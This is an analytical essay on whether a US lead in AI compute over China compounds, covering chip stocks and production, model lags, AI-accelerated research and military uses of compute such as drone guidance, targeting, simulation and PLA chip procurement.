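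In November OpenAI published a sequel, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, which estimated how often the agents succeed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without intervention, 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers also changed what they delegated over this period, so some of the improvement may come from a better choice of tasks.

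The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference. Those coding tasks are close to the work that a new chip needs before it can serve models well, so there are also limits to how far AI can free developers from CUDA.

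People still came up with the ideas that OpenAI's staff identified as important to GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the first stage of training. In an internal survey of 101 respondents, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a company without such agents would be at a real disadvantage.

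METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, tried to measure how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, which success at separate tasks does not show. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that the models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. However, METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Gains on well-defined tasks may also carry over poorly to research with vaguer goals.

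Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue against forecasts of an imminent explosion. He finds that benchmark trends imply a task length 33 times as long as agents using the same models can handle with 80 per cent reliability inside OpenAI. This undermines forecasts that treat benchmark tasks as ordinary research work. Agents may still be speeding up research, however, since a researcher can gain a lot from an agent that handles only short tasks.

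As research labour gets cheaper, compute for experiments becomes the scarcer input. O’Shei (2026) points out in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a team that writes code several times faster still has to wait for chips and power to test it. If a project takes six days of coding and four days of experiments, agents that cut the coding to one day make the project twice as fast, but even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast. To go faster than that, the team needs more compute or experiments that use less of it.

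An episode at OpenAI shows how much demand there is for spare chips. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the computing capacity it gave to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.

Scarcity of this kind raises the value of a chip lead without necessarily making the lead compound. If AI speeds up software research by a factor of 1.9 for both the leader and its rival, both advance faster but the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio grows only if the leader's larger supply of chips speeds up its research more than the rival's, and the rival can't copy the resulting methods soon enough. In the growth model, the software loop has the shortest delay but also the highest s, the rate at which followers copy.

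### Companies between the chip and the state

Often one country does the research and another makes the chip. OpenAI designed the Jalapeño chip, Broadcom turned the design into silicon, and Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, contributes boards and racks. An American AI system might improve a design overnight, but production would still have to wait until an Asian factory had capacity.

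Each government along the supply chain can slow the loop or demand something in return for not doing so. The faster designs improve, the more the loop's speed depends on the steps that AI has not accelerated, many of which take place outside the United States. More of China's supply chain is under one government, so China needs less foreign consent, but its factories have to work with inferior machines.

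Companies also sell chips across borders. If AI makes every new Nvidia chip 20 per cent better and both countries can buy it, the ratio of their compute does not change. If only one country can buy it, its compute relative to its rival's rises by up to 20 per cent as new chips replace old ones, and then stops rising. The lead compounds only if the extra compute produces another improvement that the rival also fails to obtain.

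The gain also does not go automatically to the armed forces. The companies that buy accelerators decide whether to use them for research, paying customers or government work. OpenAI built Jalapeño to serve its own products, and making a chatbot faster does not by itself add to military strength. A defence ministry has to buy the chips, rent capacity on them or compel their owners to provide it, and in each case it competes with commercial users who want as many chips as they can get.

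## How large the US-Chinese chip gap is, and how much of it reaches the models

American companies own five to eight times as much AI compute as China does, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only three to seven months. Both figures are rough, and China publishes little about its chips. By some measures the gap is widening, while by others it has barely moved.

### The stock of chips

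The simplest way to measure the gap is to count accelerators. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used shipment data to project that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a threefold lead. China's total consisted of 2.7 million chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market and 1.9 million Huawei Ascend chips. It left out smuggled chips.

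A simple chip count understates the American lead, because it counts a weak chip the same as a strong one. CSIS expected 1.9 million of China's chips to be Nvidia's H20 and B20 models, and an H20 has only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of the full-strength H200. Analysts therefore often convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. If all 1.9 million were H20s, they would equal about 285,000 H100s.

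ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts chips from every source it could identify into H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The estimated total is 2.8 million, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A colleague's estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models need for training and for serving users, was nearly the same. About 1 million of the 2.8 million are in rented data centres abroad, which leaves 1.8 million inside China. Chips designed by Chinese companies provide about half of that.

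ChinaTalk compares the Chinese total with a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. This is five times the Chinese total including rented chips, and eight times the total excluding them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone uses about 1.7 million, nearly as much as all the compute inside China.

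### New chips in 2026

The gap in new chips is much wider than the gap in the existing stock. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million, and that the average Nvidia chip will deliver about seven times as much compute as the average Ascend. That puts Nvidia's output at 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's at 880,000, a ratio of roughly 25 to 1. Other Chinese designers add perhaps a quarter to Huawei's figure, but Google and Amazon also add to the US total with their own chips.

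*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's late-2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, had forecast much the same by comparing the two companies' published roadmaps. It used deliberately generous production figures for Huawei, twice the highest public estimates for 2025. Even so, Huawei's projected output fell from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI now thinks that Huawei did make the 800,000 chips assumed for 2025, which is more than most analysts expected, but its share of compute was still tiny.

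Three shortages hold Huawei back, one of which is of advanced lithography machines. SMIC lacks ASML's best machines, so its leading process fits only 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

Another constraint is yield, the share of chips that work. Defects fall at random on a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. If 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same defect density. Huawei's earlier flagship, the Ascend 910C, had two large pieces of silicon, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank each piece by about 40 per cent. The 950 runs at about half the speed of an H100, whereas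 the 910C ran at about three-quarters, according to Huawei's disclosures about the older chip.

Memory is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower kind of memory.

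Whether the gap shrinks or grows by 2028 depends on which memory Huawei is assumed to use in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory in both years, Nvidia would make about 200 times as much compute in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028, so the gap would halve as Chinese memory makers expand. But Huawei's actual output in 2026 also relies on stockpiled foreign memory and slower memory, which is why the gap is 25 to 1. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory by 2028, the gap will quadruple to 100 to 1.

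Huawei's long-term answer is to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It plans to use this in an Ascend chip in 2030, but Nvidia is expected to stack denser layers in 2028.

### Power, large systems and concentration

China has plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that its vast construction of power plants could help it narrow the AI gap. Huawei's chips need a lot of power for the computing they do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia, puts the site at 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. China can spare that much, so more power plants would add little to its compute at present. Its advantage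 in electricity would matter more if American companies could not get enough power to run the chips they buy.

Huawei also links more chips together to make up for their weakness. Its CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72 processors. SemiAnalysis calculates that five times as many chips, each a third as fast, make the CloudMatrix faster overall than Nvidia's rack. But each CloudMatrix uses hundreds of scarce chips, so on McGuire's generous assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

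CSIS argued that the total number of chips each country has matters less than whether China can gather enough in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. It thought China could already match a cluster of 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

Satellite images now allow a partial check. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling units on its roofs, and inferred which chips were inside from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that it held about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Only two of the other Chinese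 sites they reviewed in depth were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

China has built a cluster of 100,000 chips but has not matched the larger clusters that followed elsewhere, at least at any site that Epoch AI has found. According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, the world's largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that size. The record has doubled every seven months since then, while Epoch AI projects that Horinger will take until early 2028 to reach 141,000. These comparisons could miss a good deal of China's computing capacity. CSIS suggests that China might hide large clusters in industrial plants that already use a lot of power, and reports that Chinese developers have begun to train models across several data centres at once.

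Chinese chips already run popular Chinese models for users and are beginning to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories increasingly use domestic chips but still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

Training on Chinese chips is harder. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Chinese company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

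In 2025, a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions (Geopolitechs, *Huawei Executive*). Huawei's own sales plans make this hard to accept. A year later, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company could not make enough chips for customers in China.

### Whether the ratio has grown since 2022

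The answer depends on the measure.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lead in speed of the best chip | 10× (2018), then 3× (910C against B200) | 5× to 7× (2026) | 17× |
| Nvidia's yearly output against Huawei's | 20× (2025) | 25× (2026) | 50× to 100× |
| China's share of the world's compute | about 11% (2022) | 9% to 14% (end of 2025) | n/a |

The US lead in chip speed shrank for years and then began to grow again. Epoch AI found that the lead was smallest between Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's B200. Part of the increase since then comes from the choice of number format. Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 with 8-bit numbers, and nearly seven times as fast with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process. The B300 has only twice the Ascend 950's memory bandwidth.

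China's share of the world's AI compute in 2022 has to be estimated by working backwards from later figures. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If it reached 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it was about 560,000 three years earlier. ChinaTalk counts about 63,000 H100-equivalents of advanced Nvidia and AMD chips sold legally to China before the first export controls of October 2022, or 11 per cent of that total. Including older and Chinese-made chips would raise the share somewhat. China's later share is 9 per cent counting only chips inside the country, and 14 per cent including rented ones. These estimates suggest that China's share has stayed roughly the same, though they are too imprecise to detect a modest change in either direction.

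The gap in chip stocks could stay stable while the gap in production widened because, until recently, China added to its stock by importing. In 2026 it depends more on what Huawei can make. If the five American companies buy 71 per cent of Nvidia's output this year and China adds only its own chips, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the ratio of the companies' chips to those inside China would grow from about 8 to 1 to between 10 and 11 to 1 by the end of the year.

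That would still not show that the lead compounds. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to export controls, which slow China's growth from outside. In the growth model above, the controls lower China's k and leave φ unchanged. American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, a ratio Goldman Sachs expects to reach nine by 2027, and this spending could create a feedback that widens the lead. But McGuire says Chinese companies spend less mainly because they cannot get chips to put in the data centres, which is again an effect of the controls.

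### How far behind the Chinese models are

Most measurements of the gap in models compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the lag between the two groups reasonably approximates the lag between the countries. It could overstate that lag if a Chinese company has a better model that it keeps closed.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The American company Amazon has far more chips, but its open-weight model Ergo was weaker, at 177 days behind.

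Other estimates are slightly longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mozilla's own calculation gives 4.4 months. It uses METR's data on how long a task can take a person before a model's success rate falls to 50%.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the best open-weight model in that field and scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier.

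The test scores of US and Chinese models converged during 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that, by Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, the gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year and fell to 6 per cent in June. By October it was around 3 per cent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper, and its figure may come from a different ranking. Scores can converge while the ratio of compute stays the same, as in the power-law example above.

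If effective compute grows eighteenfold a year, the conversion formula given earlier implies that a five- to eightfold US chip lead should put China seven to nine months behind. The lag in cybersecurity is close to that. On general tests it is three to four months, roughly half the predicted lag or less. Kimi's lag of 93 days corresponds to only a twofold gap in effective compute.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

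Much of AI progress comes from better methods, which spread more easily than chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues' estimate from December 2025 supports this. If software becomes six times as efficient each year while compute triples, software accounts for about 62 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

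Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. China could carry out a training run of that size. If each of Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40 per cent of the time, the site could finish 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. With Huawei's less mature software, it might take ten weeks. A data centre with 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 is therefore big enough to train a leading model, if its owners have the necessary expertise.

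They can learn much of this from others, because a company that releases an open-weight model gives its competitors a working example to study and build on. China Daily reports that a wider group of Chinese developers now matches DeepSeek's advances.

Distillation lets a follower copy abilities without knowing how the leader produced them, and it takes far less compute than discovering the same abilities by trial and error. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the capabilities that China builds from its own compute, talent and data from those it derives from the United States. Among the ways China derives capabilities, they single out distillation because it plausibly has a large influence and American companies could do something about it. Distillation cannot start until the leader releases a model, so it can help China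 catch up but cannot put it ahead. If American companies slowed down, China would slow down too if it relied on distillation, but could overtake them if it relied on its own research.

Scarce chips also give Chinese companies a reason to use hardware efficiently. Bloomberg Intelligence contrasts American laboratories, which use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, with Chinese ones, which accept somewhat lower performance in order to use much less compute. Huawei saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory for a version of the Ascend 950 chip that generates answers, and sells another version with slow memory for processing users' requests. Processing a request takes much more arithmetic per byte fetched from memory than generating an answer does, so it depends less on memory speed.

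Some of these gains are available to both sides, because an American laboratory can adopt a published Chinese method and run it on more chips. Efficiency work narrows the gap only where American laboratories have neglected it, or where it relieves a shortage they do not have.

### What test scores leave out

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and argued that equal model quality would not reflect the larger American advantage in total compute. Chinese models came close without fully catching up. The argument about compute does not depend on that forecast, because the country with more chips can run more copies of its models even when both countries' models are equally good.

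The American lead in running copies of a model is probably smaller than the lead in H100-equivalents, which measure arithmetic speed. How fast a model writes depends mostly on memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk counts China's 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at serving users. If each H20 counted as one H100 for this purpose, the total inside China would rise from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million, and the five American companies' lead would fall from 8 to 1 to less than 5 to 1.

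Compute matters at least as much for research. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the progress. OpenAI has nearly as much compute for its staff and customers as all the companies inside China combined. Its researchers can try more ideas at a realistic scale, and if the company keeps the successful ones secret, rivals have to find them with fewer experiments. Model comparisons cover only released models, so the measured lag excludes any method that has so far improved only a laboratory's internal models.

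### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

Forecasters expect the chip gap to widen at least through 2027. McGuire and Epoch AI both expect Nvidia's best chip to be about seventeen times as fast as Huawei's by then. Both forecasts depend on Huawei's plans, which have since become more ambitious. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations, up from about fourfold in its earlier roadmap. Some of that gain comes from redesigning the chips to compute with less precise numbers. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, both in chip performance and in the compute it produces.

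Even if China expanded its memory production very quickly, it would not close the gap this decade. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

Chinese models may fall further behind as a result. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months and cites export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chip systems and a crackdown on distillation. By the conversion formula, nine months corresponds to a gap in effective compute of nearly nine to one. That is close to the present ratio between the five American companies' stock of chips and the stock inside China, so we would expect a lag of about nine months if China lost its shortcuts, even if the chip gap grew no further. If the ratio of the two stocks eventually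 rose to 25 to 1, the ratio in this year's production, the lag would be about 13 months.

So far, though, open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones. Mozilla finds that the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. The forecasts could still be right, because new chips take months to affect models. Cottier and Bye allow four months between the sale of a Huawei chip and its use, and training a leading model takes about three months more. Most of the chips that the two countries add in 2026 will therefore affect the models of 2027.

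## Whether a compute lead becomes military power

A state with ten times its rival's compute gains almost no advantage in guiding a drone to a target, but it may gain a large one in finding flaws in the rival's computer networks. The premise that better AI gives military power therefore holds for only some uses.

*AI Sovereignty* (2026) proposes measuring a nation's power in agentic AI partly by its raw compute, in zettaflops (10²¹ operations a second). In those units, the eightfold American lead in chips is about 14 to 1.8. Most military tasks could not use that much compute, so the ratio matters only for those that could.

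### Military uses ranked by their need for compute

| Use | Compute needed (rough) | What a tenfold compute lead adds |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | One small chip per weapon | Almost nothing |
| Image analysis | Hundreds to thousands of accelerators | Little, once software has searched every image |
| Planning and decision support | Tens of thousands of accelerators | More plans compared, until officers can't use them |
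| Weapons simulation | As much as a state can spare | Ten times as many runs, or 1.8 times finer detail |
| Cyber operations by many agents | As much as a state can spare | Ten times as many agents searching at once |

Terminal guidance steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. In Ukraine, a drone pilot picks a target on the camera image, and software locks onto it and keeps the drone flying towards it if jamming cuts the radio link. The software runs on an edge chip, a small, low-power processor inside the weapon. NDU Press (2026) credits such "pixel-lock" techniques with defeating Russian jamming. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites a finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the strikes remained imprecise.

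This capability is cheap. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each, and Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so equipping all of them would cost about $1 billion a year. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces run models with only millions of parameters on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a chip about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. A few accelerators are enough to train a model of that size. Russia also uses Jetson chips in its drones and buys them on the grey market.

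Chip quality still matters on board a drone, because a state whose edge chips perform more operations per watt can build a better one, whatever the size of its data centres. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that fit on edge chips perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and reasoning models take too long to make decisions in combat. An H200 would run these models faster, but it draws about 700 watts, more than a small drone can spare.

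Image analysis needs larger computers, but the supply of images soon becomes the limit. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres, so an image of them with one pixel per square metre would contain 3.6 × 10¹⁴ pixels. A common type of detection network needs about 400,000 operations per pixel, so 100 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could search the image for ships in an hour. No country has the satellites to take such an image every hour. More elaborate models need far more compute, but an analyst can use them only on the few places that the detection network flags.

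The US military's experience with Maven, a targeting system from the American software company Palantir, suggests the same. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Maven could process targets much faster than US forces were striking them. Extra compute might have helped officers choose better targets, but it would not have supplied more aircraft or bombs. Steckler adds that US forces struggled to get favourable operational or strategic results from the bombing.

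In planning and decision support, language models combine intelligence reports and recommend actions. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* says that AI is cutting decision times from days to minutes and recommends smaller military staffs built around the technology. If 10,000 officers each ran ten agents and one H100 could serve five agents, they would need 20,000 H100s, or about 1 per cent of the compute inside China. An army with access to that share of its country's chips could run these agents even if its rival had more compute nationally.

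A tenfold lead could matter less in military planning than in chess, where a program that searches more positions usually beats one that searches fewer. Commanders have incomplete information, and they may lose touch with their computers. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, points out that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so troops can't build them into weapons or field equipment. An enemy can jam the connection or, as *AI Sovereignty* notes, attack the data centre.

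Weapons simulation can use almost any amount of compute. To simulate the air around a missile, engineers divide space into small cells and calculate what happens in each cell at each time step. Halving the width of the cells makes eight times as many and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the work grows sixteenfold. Ten times the compute therefore makes the cells only about 1.8 times finer. Using it to test ten times as many designs at the same level of detail is the larger gain. A lead in AI accelerators may provide less than this, because many physics simulations need high-precision arithmetic and recent accelerators are designed mainly for low precision.

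Cyber operations have no obvious ceiling either, because each extra copy of a model can examine another program or probe another network.

### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests to suppliers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used these to study what the PLA wants from AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. It focuses on command, intelligence, targeting and related tasks, and mostly leaves chip purchases for later work.

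The requests cover nearly every use in the table. PLA units wanted software to pick out submarines in sonar data, track satellites and find targets in satellite images. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Some projects to map normal ocean conditions also asked for computing resources, because detecting an unusual object requires a large record of what is normal. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests to Probasco and colleagues that they were for experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

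CSET's later paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026), deals with chips directly. It describes a May 2025 request from a PLA laboratory for sixteen H100s. The laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek and Alibaba models to help model the electromagnetic and infrared characteristics that determine how an object appears to radar and heat sensors. Another unit asked for a server with H20s for simulation. A third wanted 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Other requests sought DeepSeek models to command groups of drones and to support a cyber range, a closed network on which units practise attack and defence.

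Some Chinese military units have contracted to buy advanced American AI chips. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the corporate-intelligence company WireScreen, examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540, about one in seven, name specific accelerators. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 (a weakened version of the A100 for the Chinese market) in 70, and the H100 in 58. The buyers include the Rocket Force, the Air Force and the Cyberspace Force.

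The largest contract WireScreen found was worth about $55 million. The National University of Defense Technology, which the United States has blacklisted since 2015, awarded it for a cluster of 474 nodes. If each node held eight accelerators, a common design, the cluster would have about 3,800. Even if all were as fast as an H100, they would equal 0.2 per cent of the compute inside China. The laboratory's sixteen H100s would equal less than a thousandth of 1 per cent.

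Those fractions are small enough that national shortages need not hold back such work. China could lose half its compute and still supply these projects many times over, if its government gave them priority. The PLA may have much larger projects that it does not advertise, and neither CSET nor WireScreen could count classified purchases.

Procurement records also can't show how much the PLA received or what it did with it. A request shows only that someone wanted a product, and even a contract does not prove delivery. WireScreen's study, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), found that export controls had caused friction and shortages without stopping access. WireScreen counted documents, each of which may ask for one chip or thousands. Some of the A100 records may date from the period before October 2022 when China could still buy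 that chip legally. CSET could not tell whether the projects in its February study produced anything that worked, and neither organisation has shown that an American chip made a PLA unit more effective in battle.

### Whether the PLA needs American chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China doesn't need them to build up its military. But McFaul and Bresnick have found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware made between 2023 and 2026. WireScreen found that military units often tried to put Nvidia accelerators inside servers from approved Chinese brands to make the purchases look domestic, which strongly suggests that they had a use for the chips.

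The records show that the PLA does not avoid American chips, but they leave open whether it could manage without them. Huawei should make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, and 32 of them do about as much arithmetic as 16 H100s. Even matching the 3,800-accelerator cluster would take only about 7,600 Ascends, or 0.5 per cent of that output. The PLA would have to rewrite software and accept delays, but it could probably replace the American chips in every purchase described here. Many of the requests that CSET reviewed already require domestic technology. Huang has a commercial interest in the question, but the modest quantities in the records support this part of his argument.

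McFaul and Bresnick also argue that the PLA adopts models from China's commercial laboratories, which build the country's strongest models and trained many of them on American-designed chips. Huang would find this harder to answer than their other argument. An army can benefit from a cluster of 50,000 chips without owning any of them. If a shortage delays DeepSeek's next model by six months, the PLA gets it six months late, however many chips the PLA itself has.

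Gregory Allen, who helped to develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, also worries that advanced American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, 2026). The size of that threat depends on how quickly each army can turn a better model into a better way of fighting.

### Adoption, numbers and organisation

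Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks a lead in models hardly matters because armies adopt AI so slowly. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he supposed that the best American labs were six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones. If the US military is five or even ten years behind the frontier in adopting AI, he argued, a one-year advantage "means nothing".

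Slow adoption doesn't cancel a lead if both sides are equally slow. If American models are six months ahead of China's and each military takes five years to adopt them, the US military stays six months ahead. If the PLA takes only four years, it moves six months ahead of the US military, even though Chinese laboratories are still behind. A small difference in the speed of adoption can outweigh the lead in models, which is a good reason to care more about adoption than about chips.

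Scharre also doubts that the Pentagon gives AI as much priority as its leaders claim. He cites a Bloomberg estimate, a couple of years old when he spoke, that AI accounted for about 1 per cent of US defence spending. At that share, AI would get about $10 billion of the roughly $1 trillion appropriated for 2026. But this share understates the resources behind military AI, because commercial companies pay for the data centres and most of the work on the models.

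The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe class AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology whose military effects arrived slowly and spread through many parts of the economy. A country can invent such a technology and still fall behind one with more engineers and firms able to apply it. Steckler draws on Ding's work and Michael Horowitz's theory that the speed of adoption depends on organisational change as well as money. He sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, including unsolved technical problems, slow procurement and commanders' distrust. In 2024, for example, the captain of an American warship fighting Yemen's Houthi forces postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

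Some adoption is much faster than the five to ten years Scharre estimates. Anthropic's contract to provide frontier models on classified networks dates from July 2025, and by August 2026 Steckler had described Claude's part in the strikes on Iran. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, a PLA unit asked for a cyber range that worked with the company's models. These cases involve software that an organisation can add to computers it already has. Scharre's estimate is more plausible for drone swarms or uncrewed ships, which require new equipment, training and tactics.

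War would speed up adoption. Ukraine has cut its approval process for uncrewed systems from a year or two to as little as two weeks. Steckler expects a major war with China to remove most of the obstacles in the United States too, but says the United States could not quickly build the drone factories it would need. America's lead in advanced accelerators would not relieve a shortage of parts such as motors. The United States depends on China for batteries and rare earths, and China is on course to control the market for the simple chips that handle flight control and communications.

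The PLA has organisational problems too. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 Chinese articles and found that PLA writers worried about scarce data, weak algorithms and officers who know little about AI. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA wants AI decision support partly to compensate for its officers' weaknesses, but an officer who plans badly may also struggle to notice when a machine's plan is bad. Scharre concedes that it is unclear which army will adopt AI better.

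The number of weapons may matter more than their quality. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study, examines the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralized and decentralized command, and cyber offence and cyber defence. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the study's example, in which 300 excellent uncrewed fighters lose to 950 cheaper ones despite being nine times as lethal.

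The result follows from Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition in which a force's strength equals the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. The better fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheaper ones have 950², or 902,500. If a compute lead doubled the quality of each fighter on one side, the other side could make up for it with 41 per cent more fighters. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as an uncrewed fighter would, so a crewed aircraft would have to be about 22 times as good to match the uncrewed fighters that the same money could buy.

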